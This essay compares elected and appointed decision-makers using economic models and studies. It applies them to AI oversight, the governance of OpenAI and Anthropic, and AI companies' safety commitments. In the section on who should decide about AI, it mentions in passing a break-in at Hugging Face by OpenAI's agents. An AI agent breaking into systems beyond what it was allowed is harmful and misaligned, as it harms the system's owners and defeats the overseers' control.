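Maskin and Tirole's judge answers to nobody, but most senior civil servants want a good reputation or a good next job. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) includes this motive in its model. An official's results depend on effort, ability and luck, and outsiders see only the results. A politician needs results good enough to win re-election and gains nothing from doing better, while a bureaucrat wants professional peers to think them talented and so benefits from every improvement in results.

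This matters most on tasks where ability varies widely. Results then mostly reflect talent, so a little extra effort is less likely to swing an election. A bureaucrat, however, has more reason to work hard, because peers infer more about ability from good results. Suppose that luck has a variance of 1, that the burden of effort is half its square, and that officials value re-election and reputation equally. When the variance of ability is 0.25, the politician puts in 0.36 units of effort and the bureaucrat 0.20. When it is 4, the politician puts in 0.18 and the bureaucrat 0.80. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats suit difficult technical tasks, and add that peers can judge such work when voters can't.

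Their 2004 working paper of the same name looks at other features of a task, including whether the public is likely to change its mind. A law can give a bureaucrat a fixed goal, but it can't easily anticipate every change in what people want. Politicians follow such changes because their jobs depend on it. Alesina and Tabellini think this is why politicians keep control of foreign policy. Tasks can also be split. For example, the British government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it.

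Bureaucrats have the advantage when a policy is time-inconsistent, meaning that a government has good reason to announce it and later has good reason to abandon it. For example, a government may promise low inflation. Once workers and firms have agreed wages on that basis, a burst of unexpected inflation would reduce unemployment, which will tempt a politician facing an election. People foresee this and don't believe the promise. A central banker whose only task is to control inflation has less reason to break such a promise. Bureaucrats also tend to take a longer view, partly because many serve terms longer than the electoral cycle.

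An interest group can legally help a politician by contributing to a campaign, but it may have to bribe a bureaucrat. This makes bureaucrats harder to capture where courts are effective, and the working paper gives the regulation of public utilities as an example of a job that should go to bureaucrats. The advantage disappears where bribery is easy. It also shrinks if the industry can offer officials well-paid jobs when they leave government, a problem that Alesina and Tabellini mention only in a footnote.

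Politicians are better than appointed officials at compensating people who lose from a policy. A politician who wants a new highway can compensate the people whose property it would spoil, and has reason to, because their votes count too. An official told to build the best possible highway has neither the authority nor much reason to do so. When the task is to divide up money, politicians have an incentive to pay off a bare majority and neglect everyone else, and a bureaucrat with clear instructions to be fair may do better. In India, a non-political commission distributes some federal money to the states, and a commission that includes politicians distributes more. Stuti Khemani found that the non-political commission kept closer to the official goals of equity.

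However, politicians usually decide which tasks to delegate, and they have their own reasons. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (2005), Alesina and Tabellini argue that politicians tend to delegate risky tasks so that someone else takes the blame when things go wrong, and to keep tasks that attract campaign contributions or help them build coalitions. A legislature's decision to give a job to an independent agency is therefore weak evidence that the agency is the right body to do it.

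### Electricity prices and discrimination cases

Some American states elect the commissioners who regulate electricity companies, and in others elected politicians appoint them. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley 2002) reviews research on the two systems, including work by Besley and Stephen Coate. They compared 40 states that kept the same system from 1960 to 1997, allowing for differences in costs, population and the economy. Households in states that elected their regulators paid about $60 a year less, at 1992 prices. Those states were also less likely to let companies pass on cost increases.

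Besley and Coate attribute this to the way elections bundle issues. Few people choose a governor based on electricity policy, so a governor can appoint a regulator who favors the electricity companies and lose hardly any votes. When voters elect the regulator directly, electricity is the only issue.

States that elected their regulators had cheaper electricity, but they also had more power cuts between 1984 and 1997. One possible reason is that companies with lower revenues invested less in the network. Customers see the price on every bill, while neglected equipment may take years to fail, so regulators may have been pandering when they kept prices low. However, Besley calls the evidence on investment suggestive, and low prices may instead have mostly reduced shareholders' profits. He also cites Werner Troesken's history of American gas companies. The companies feared that once they had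 paid for their equipment, local regulators would cut prices to win popularity. This is the same time-inconsistency problem that arises with inflation. State commissions were further from the voters, which made it easier for towns to attract investment.

The electricity study's largest weakness is that states choose whether to elect or appoint their regulators. States that elect them may differ in some lasting way that also lowers prices, and comparing states that never switched cannot rule this out. The finding about costs is somewhat stronger, because it rests on how prices moved within states as costs changed. When Guerriero (2006), in *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, tried to account for how states choose, the effect of electing regulators seemed to disappear, but the effect of electing the judges who review their decisions remained. So a state that switched to electing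 regulators might not save its households the $60.

Maskin and Tirole describe work by Besley and Abigail Payne, who found that people file more charges of employment discrimination in states where judges face re-election, and the fewest where appointed judges serve for life. Besley and Payne think that facing re-election makes judges more generous with damages, which encourages people to sue. Maskin and Tirole treat this as a sign of pandering. They may be right, but the number of charges doesn't show how many were justified, and elected judges could be taking discrimination more seriously. Maskin and Tirole also mention work by Henning Bohn and Robert Inman suggesting that elected judges can be more independent than appointed ones. That would make sense if the appointed judges owed their jobs to the politicians whose actions they had to review.

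### City treasurers

Low prices and generous damages are both popular, so neither study can easily separate good work from pandering. *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers* (Whalley 2010) examines city treasurers in California, whose job makes the two easier to tell apart. Treasurers manage their cities' debts but do not decide how much to borrow, and some cities elect them while others appoint them. Paying less interest on the same debt is better for residents, and hardly anyone votes on it.

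Cities that appoint treasurers could differ in many ways from cities that elect them, so Whalley used local referendums on whether to switch from electing to appointing. A city where 51% voted for the change is probably much like one where 49% did, except that only the first got an appointed treasurer. If borrowing costs differ sharply between cities just above and just below 50%, the method of selection is the likely cause.

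Whalley's estimates changed a fair amount between versions, but all of them found that appointing the treasurer cut borrowing costs. The first version put the reduction at 13% to 23%. A revised version later that year estimated 20% to 29% from close referendums, and 17% to 31% from an ordinary comparison of cities that adjusted for their economies and populations. *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (2013), the published article, reports 19% to 31%.

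Most of the saving came from refinancing, which meant replacing expensive old debt when interest rates fell and took attention and skill. A treasurer can also save money by making banks compete to sell the city's bonds instead of picking one in advance, perhaps a campaign donor. Whalley found little sign that appointed treasurers did better at this, so favours to donors don't seem to explain the gap. Expertise might explain it, since a candidate for elected treasurer usually needs only to live in the city and have no criminal conviction, while a city that appoints its treasurer can look for somebody with a finance degree. Whalley tried to check this by collecting treasurers' qualifications, but the cities' records were too incomplete.

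This is good evidence that appointees do better at technical work. It applies most directly to cities where the vote was close, and Whalley warns against generalising from such a specialised job.

### Who should decide about AI?

Nobody has run a comparable study on AI, so the best one can do is check which of the models' conditions hold. This varies from one AI decision to another.

Appointees seem better suited than elected officials to testing whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The public's guess would be little better than chance, finding the answer is expensive, testers differ greatly in ability, and few people outside the field can tell good testing from bad. Under these conditions, appointees are the better choice in both theoretical models, and the treasurer study supports the same choice, so this conclusion applies to AI better than any other.

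Maskin and Tirole's advice to give the most important decisions to elected officials applies less well to AI. It relies on officials caring about their legacy. An official who goes to war will be remembered for it, but one who delays the release of a dangerous AI model may have nothing to show except the delay. The advice also relies on a second decision following the first, because in the simplest version of their model, elections help the public only by replacing some bad officials before the next decision. Maskin and Tirole note that this benefit shrinks as the first decision becomes more important. If the first decision is irreversible and nothing afterwards matters much, only the first-round scores count, and a politician can at best tie with a judge. The judge scores 0.7, as does a politician who cares about legacy, while one who panders scores 0.6.

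That doesn't mean an unelected official should have unlimited discretion over irreversible decisions. If *π* is 0.7, there is a 30% chance that the official wants the wrong thing, and nobody could remove them. Maskin and Tirole argue that officials who don't face elections should have less discretion than those who do. The model also leaves out legitimacy. People may reasonably object to an unelected expert making a decision that could change everyone's lives, even if the expert is more likely to be right.

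Some mistakes will come to light sooner than others. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents took months to understand, which is well within one electoral term. A secret loyalty built into a government's AI systems, or a gradual dependence on one supplier, could stay hidden through several elections. Elections would do little to discipline politicians over such mistakes, and politicians would be likely to pander to voters. They might approve a dangerous system that people like, or ban a useful one that frightens them.

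Other questions about AI are mainly about values, such as how much risk to accept for a faster cure for cancer, or who should pay when AI puts people out of work. There are three reasons to prefer elected politicians for these questions: experts have no special authority on them, opinions may shift quickly, and somebody will have to compensate the people who lose out.

One compromise is to copy the Bank of England, with a legislature deciding how much risk is acceptable and an agency deciding whether a particular model exceeds that limit. This would also help with time inconsistency. A government that had promised to block dangerous models might be reluctant to block a popular one just before an election, and an agency whose only job was to apply the limit would find it easier to keep the promise. But the risk from an AI model, unlike inflation, has no agreed measure. The agency would have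 to choose one, and in doing so it would make some of the value judgments that the legislature was supposed to make.

Career incentives may work less well for AI than for central banking. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, bureaucrats work hard to impress future employers, which serves the public if those employers value what the public values. For an official who tests frontier models, a likely future employer is a company that makes them. That official has good reason to look skilled, but perhaps also to avoid a reputation for blocking releases. Limiting which jobs officials may take afterwards would reduce the problem, but it might also deter good candidates.

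### Appointees who can lose their jobs

The word "appointed" covers people in very different positions. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, the president had won an election, the defense secretary served at the president's pleasure, and the federal judges had life tenure. Only the judges resemble the judge in Maskin and Tirole's model. Maskin and Tirole say their results apply to civil servants whose actions don't appreciably affect how long they keep their jobs. They acknowledge that most appointed officials answer to a superior, but leave this out because they would then have to model what the superior wants and believes.

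The head of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre is not a judge in this sense either, since one director lasted only days. Suppose such an official knows that the unpopular action is right, but works for a pandering president who will dismiss anyone who takes it. An official who wants to keep the job will take the popular action. The public then gets the first-round score of a pandering politician, 0.6 in the example, and loses the benefit of the official's knowledge. It may do worse if the president wants something neither popular nor right, because voters can't remove the official and may never learn what the official would have advised.

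Officials can perform well even when a superior can fire them. City managers in California could hire, fire and promote appointed treasurers, so these treasurers weren't judges in Maskin and Tirole's sense, but they still did better than elected ones. However, a treasurer's boss also wants the city to pay less interest, and can see from the accounts whether it does. The head of an AI testing agency might have a boss who would prefer not to hear that an important company's model is unsafe, and the accounts wouldn't show that the agency had kept quiet. A fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct, would make such an official more like Maskin and Tirole's judges. So would a duty to publish test results, because a superior would then find it harder to punish an unwelcome finding without anyone noticing.

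The same reasoning applies to companies. Researchers in corporate finance argue that managers who fear a takeover or dismissal choose projects that pay off quickly, even when slower ones would be better, and Maskin and Tirole compare their model with this work. An AI company's chief executive is in a similar position if shareholders can replace them but can't tell whether a delay for safety was wise. Giving power over the chief executive to people the shareholders can't remove might help, provided those people share the public's aims and are willing to use the power.

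## Company charters and what happened when they were tested

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given power over their managers to people whom shareholders did not choose. How effective that power is depends partly on each company's governing documents, which together determine who can appoint, overrule or dismiss the managers, who can change those rules, and who can sue if the managers ignore them. The main document is the charter, which a company files with the state where it is incorporated. Courts can enforce a charter, so it is harder to drop than a pledge.

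Outsiders usually see only some of these documents. Fried and Reiter wrote their legal study of both companies, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), without access to Anthropic's agreement with its investors, which could take away powers that the public charter grants.

### Public benefit corporations

Both companies are public benefit corporations, a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have to put stockholders first, though they can usually get away with modest or occasional sacrifices of profit. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

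The law doesn't say how much weight each of the three should get. Fried and Reiter, who are worried about investors, point out that directors could give profit 20% and the other two 40% each. But a board that gave profit 90% could probably defend that too. A decision is lawful if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Fried and Reiter found no Delaware case that gives directors more guidance.

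If such a company releases a model that its own staff think is dangerous, members of the public can't sue it for neglecting its public benefit, because the directors owe them no duty concerning that benefit. Only stockholders can enforce the balancing rule, and in an unlisted company they need at least 2% of the shares. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so 2% would be worth about $17 billion. Investors with that much money in a company seldom sue to make it earn less. Even if they won, OpenAI's charter would spare the directors from paying damages unless the directors had a conflict of interest. A stock-market listing lowers the 2% threshold but leaves the test for directors just as easy to pass.

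So this legal form protects managers who want to give up profit for safety, but it does little to make other managers do the same. That requires someone with power over the board.

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors. Donations didn't cover its plans, so in 2019 the board moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any surplus would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and apparently had no obligation except to the nonprofit's mission.

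Since nobody outside the board could remove these directors, they were close to the "judges" in Maskin and Tirole's model. On 17 November 2023 four of the six dismissed Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to press reports collected by Fried and Reiter, the directors also thought he was commercialising products too hastily, and they had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had clashed with one of them, Helen Toner, over a research paper of hers that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Personal dislike may also have played a part.

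The decision lasted five days. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, had heard the news only minutes before the public. It pressed for Altman's return, then announced that he and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to join them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. OpenAI's strategy chief told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. On 22 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and every director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to step down.

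The directors had the legal power that the documents gave them. No court overruled them, and no investor had the votes to. But they could not stop the staff and Microsoft from rebuilding the business elsewhere. If the directors had held out, they might have been left running an almost empty company while the same people built the same systems at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them. Employees who owned shares had a financial reason to want Altman back. Many may also have trusted him more than they trusted directors who had given only a brief explanation.

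Fried and Reiter conclude that the board achieved the opposite of what it wanted. Altman stayed, most of the directors who had opposed him left, and Sutskever and Murati, reportedly among the more safety-minded researchers, later founded competitors. As they suggest, OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result, but nobody can observe how it would have developed if the board had done nothing.

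### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a large stake but not have control. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had apparently made new funding conditional on removing the cap on profits. Some former employees objected and filed a brief urging a federal court to take the constraints of the original nonprofit seriously, as The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* describes.

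The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more influence, because OpenAI needed their approval to change the nonprofit's role. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would keep the nonprofit in control but still remove the cap on profits. Altman told employees that this was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler". The attorneys general approved the plan in October, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company. Microsoft had 27%, and other investors and staff had 47%.

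The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can veto a change to its public benefit. The attorneys general also set conditions on safety:

- When directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission and must ignore profit. The charter frees them from liability for doing so.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
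- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

If the Foundation appoints directors who act against the mission, or fails to remove them, the attorneys general can apparently intervene.

A director who wanted to stop a dangerous release would now be on firmer legal ground than the 2023 board was. But at the start, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation was largely supervising itself. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, writes that Altman selected the current board. Fried told her that these directors are no more constrained than their predecessors, meaning they could still ruin investors. For the public, the more likely failure is that they never use their powers. Fried and Reiter doubt that the directors will confront management soon, since engineers could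 again leave for other companies and rivals would probably carry on with whatever OpenAI stopped.

OpenAI also dropped the word "safe" from its mission, which had been to build AGI that is safe and benefits all of humanity. Fried doesn't think this matters much, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety.

That leaves much of the enforcement to two state officials with many other duties, and Fried and Reiter suspect these officials may lack the will, means or political influence to do it well. In 2025 the officials did stop OpenAI from ending the nonprofit's control, but they had leverage then because OpenAI had come to them for approval. OpenAI doesn't need their approval for each new model, and they might never learn that the safety committee had let a dangerous one through.

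### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018, and sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a commercial business, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted $150 billion for a charitable trust, an end to the for-profit structure, and Altman's removal from the board (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he was suing because he couldn't have sole control. Musk also had a competing company, xAI.

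The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

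A court dismisses a late claim whether or not it is true, so the verdict is not evidence about whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise. OpenAI can't fairly cite it as proof that they didn't.

The testimony is more informative than the verdict. Gioino reports that former directors testified that Altman misled them, and AP lists former directors Toner and Tasha McCauley among the witnesses who spoke about his dismissal. Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie under oath, and the other side's lawyers can question them, so this is better evidence than anonymous remarks to journalists. But both women lost their seats when Altman returned, so their evidence comes from one side of a quarrel. The jury didn't have to decide whether to believe the former directors. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled this, because Musk's claims were about the charity and the money, and a court could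 have decided them without ruling on whether Altman had been honest with his board.

Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, revealed at the trial that his stake in the company was worth about $30 billion.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic had no charity to convert and could design its arrangements from scratch. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the aim was to give directors the accountability and incentives to balance profit against the public benefit. The trust is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a stated purpose rather than to serve particular beneficiaries, as a trust normally does.

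The Trust holds Class T shares, which carry no right to dividends but let it elect part of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who advised on the design, describes a plan for the Trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust now elects four of the board's seven members. It has up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms and may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company chose the first five, and trustees now choose new ones in consultation with it.

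Fried and Reiter found several limits on the control that the Trust got from its right to elect four of seven directors, under the arrangements that applied before Anthropic listed its shares. Some decisions could require the votes of 61% of the directors, and the Trust's four made up only 57%. The alternative was to get the agreement of a director whom certain investors appointed. The list of these decisions was in the private agreement with investors, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the Trust's four directors could do without help. The Trust was also entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions, but it couldn't veto them.

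The Trust's appointments have been fairly conventional. In April 2026 its four directors were Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Jay Kreps, who runs a software company; Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis; and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Because Amodei is part of management, the board is less independent of management than one might expect with four Trust appointees, although the Trust can apparently remove them at any time.

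Of the first five trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, was still serving in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the other trustees at that time as Stubbs; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. One seat was empty. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a founder of an AI alignment research centre, but none of the four serving in October had made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees could find it hard to tell when the company's own safety staff were wrong, though they can take expert advice, and people who have run large institutions may be better at standing up to a chief executive.

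The empty seat had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge. Anthropic announced his appointment as a trustee in January 2026, and in August he left to become an executive at the company. Trustees who own no shares may still hope for a job there. Nothing suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee, but a waiting period between the two roles would remove the doubt.

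The most disputed feature is what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the terms of the Trust, and presumably dismiss the trustees, without the trustees' consent. When they wrote in May 2026, Anthropic had not revealed how large that majority had to be. Its advisers had said only that it would rise over time, as the technology became more powerful.

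| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the board | The Foundation elects every director | The Trust elects four of seven |
| Who chooses the overseers | The Foundation's own directors | The serving trustees, in consultation with the company |
| The overseers' financial interest | The Foundation owned 26% in 2025 | None |
| Duty on safety questions | Directors must consider only the mission | Directors balance the mission against other interests |
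| Who can remove the overseers | Nobody directly, though two attorneys general can intervene | A large majority of stockholders |

Fried thinks the kill switch makes Anthropic's arrangement better, because trustees who could lose their jobs will be careful not to push investors too far and so are less likely to cause a collapse like OpenAI's. Fried and Reiter admit that the switch also makes trustees less able to protect the public. They expect that investors wouldn't use it if humanity were really in danger, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention. But people would probably disagree about whether the danger was real. In 2023, some of OpenAI's directors apparently thought that safety was at stake, while most of the staff and the largest investor sided with Altman.

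### What the stock-market listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing also changed who has power over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for investors, describes a single new share, Class F, that the seven co-founders own jointly. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Early in the year each co-founder owned slightly less than 2% of the company, so the share gave a majority of these votes to seven people who together owned less than 14%.

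The founders can therefore fill the three seats that the Trust doesn't. If the Trust keeps Daniela Amodei in one of its four seats, founders and their nominees will have a majority of the board. Employees also received special shares that carry votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz interprets the arrangement to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only after enough founders have left.

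Before the listing, it took a large majority of stockholders to overrule Anthropic's trustees. Now the founders and staff could apparently do it together. A similar group defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff would have a legal right to overrule the trustees. How much this protects the public depends largely on whether they remain committed to safety as their shares become more valuable.

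Kahn reports that critics have a different objection, that the founders and the Trust leave ordinary shareholders little say. The public might welcome this, because shareholders could otherwise press for faster releases. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burned through billions of dollars. Investors who dislike its decisions can still sell, and a falling share price would put pressure on managers and on staff who own shares.

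Investors' willingness to buy Anthropic's shares is some evidence of how much profit they expected it to give up for safety. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for a company that has to balance their interests against a public benefit. If they had expected Anthropic to give up large profits, demand would probably have been weaker. The record sale suggests that they didn't expect this, or that they thought the business would grow enough to make up for it. Nobody can tell which, because there is no identical company without the Trust to compare it with.

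Anthropic also said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for charitable donations and possibly for helping people who lose their jobs to AI. At a valuation of $2 trillion, those shares would be worth $100 billion. The fund would give some of the public a share of the money but no say in how the company behaves.

In May 2026 OpenAI was also moving towards a stock market listing. Fried thinks that if the Foundation's powers deter investors from paying a reasonable price, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the terms they agreed in 2025. A refusal would suggest that the terms can withstand pressure from investors.

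### Founder control

Altman testified at the trial that OpenAI's founders did not think AGI could be under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". At some of OpenAI's competitors, one person has that control. The investment platform Webull reports that Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, and that Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also has shares with extra votes, and its two founders own most of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic at about 2%, so without the supervoting shares the founders would have few votes.

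Founder control can benefit the public because a founder like Zuckerberg could delay a model for a year without worrying that shareholders would replace him. But if he doesn't want to delay it, nobody inside the company can outvote him, and the public has to rely on laws, courts and employees who are willing to resign. Anthropic's founders have less power than Zuckerberg as long as the Trust elects most of the board and is prepared to disagree with them.

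Overseers of this kind may not help much if only one or two companies have them. Fried and Reiter argue that competitors without them will rush into any profitable work that the others give up. The law professors Fan and Nguyen propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee on their boards. If such a rule applied to every frontier developer, it would put competitors on a more equal footing. However, a committee is only as independent as the people who appoint it, and a founder with most of the votes could replace any member who caused trouble. The rule would also need to protect the members, perhaps by copying the conditions that OpenAI accepted.

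### Before and during a crisis

The oldest case of this kind is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that the consumer goods company Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board with a majority of independent directors, who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew an Israeli licence, because the licensee sold ice cream in the occupied territories. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever enabled the licensee to keep selling the ice cream permanently, against the directors' wishes.

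The directors' position was also weaker than it had looked. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company. The new company introduced a nine-year term limit, which disqualified the chair and two other directors, and the rest resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court, so it is still unsettled what the documents signed in 2000 mean.

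Fried and Reiter take this case and OpenAI's as a warning against overseers whom investors can't remove. Their warning rests on only two cases, seen largely from the investors' side, and Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes the study covers. But both cases show that one can learn little from a long quiet period. Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever got along for twenty years, at least in public, and then fell out over a subject nobody had thought of when they signed the agreement.

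In October 2023, a reader of OpenAI's documents could have learned that the directors had the power to dismiss Altman and that investors had no vote on it. This was accurate and useful, but the reader could not have predicted from the documents that nine in ten employees would threaten to leave, or that the directors would give way within a week. Readers today can learn that OpenAI's safety committee has the power to halt a release and that Anthropic's trustees elect four directors, but not whether either group would act against a popular chief executive with billions of dollars at stake.

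Outsiders could learn more before a disaster happens. If OpenAI's committee delayed a profitable model, or Anthropic's trustees rejected a director whom the founders wanted, and the decision stood, that would be better evidence of the overseers' power than any clause in a charter. Neither company has to announce such decisions, but both would have good reason to if they wanted the public to trust their overseers.

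## Promises compared with conduct

Anyone can read a company's charter to learn who may overrule its managers, but finding out how the managers behave takes other evidence, such as a comparison of what the company promised with what it did. AI companies have made many public promises since 2023, and researchers have started to check them.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence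 that the 16 companies had kept these promises. It broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using their original wording, and searched documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 otherwise.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the first six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple.

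Wang and colleagues gave a zero both when they found no relevant document and when they found one that fell short, so a zero doesn't mean that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything to the public, so a company could keep the other seven and stay silent about them. Silence is easiest to excuse on the security of model weights, because describing the defences in detail would help thieves. Some of the companies also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. The study measures how much evidence the companies gave the public, and they did badly on that.

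High scores also need careful interpretation. The study used only what companies published about themselves, so a company that announced a good policy and then ignored it could still score well. Some indicators, such as whether a company advances AI safety research, cover things that several of these companies would probably have done without promising anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether signing changed what they did.

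The White House also promised in 2023 to "take decisive action to keep Americans safe", but it created no mechanism for monitoring the companies. The 2026 White House accord is meant to fill that gap with outside auditors.

### Seoul and the safety index

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that is easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds.

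*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 12 companies had frameworks of this kind by early 2026, so at least four of the original signatories had apparently not kept the simplest part of the promise. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline and did not publish a final version until August 2025. That same month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said that it was fulfilling its commitments, and had described the March version as experimental. The dispute was partly about what counts as a release, which a more precise promise would have settled.

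The *AI Safety Index* is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked highest, each with a C+. Meta, which had scored at least 60% in the White House study, got a grade in the D range.

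Both results for Meta could be right, because Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of doing something, while the institute's experts judged whether it was doing enough. A yes-or-no score leaves less room for the scorer's opinions but gives full marks for a token effort. Expert grades can distinguish a serious effort from a token one, but they depend on who sits on the panel, and a company might reasonably object when a campaigning organisation picks the members. Neither method gives much weight to how much a company must give up to keep a promise.

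### A promise to pause

Following a promise for several years can show what happens when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good candidate because the company publishes each version with a list of changes.

The policy began in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. The only exception based on others' actions was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

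Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes the history of later changes:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Anthropic tests its models every six months instead of every three, and describes the required safeguards in less detail |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | It drops a promise to have tests for the next safety level ready in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Its ASL-3 security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
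| 3.0 | February 2026 | It rewrites the whole policy and drops the pause commitment |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | It clarifies the threshold for AI that automates AI research, and notes that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | It redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
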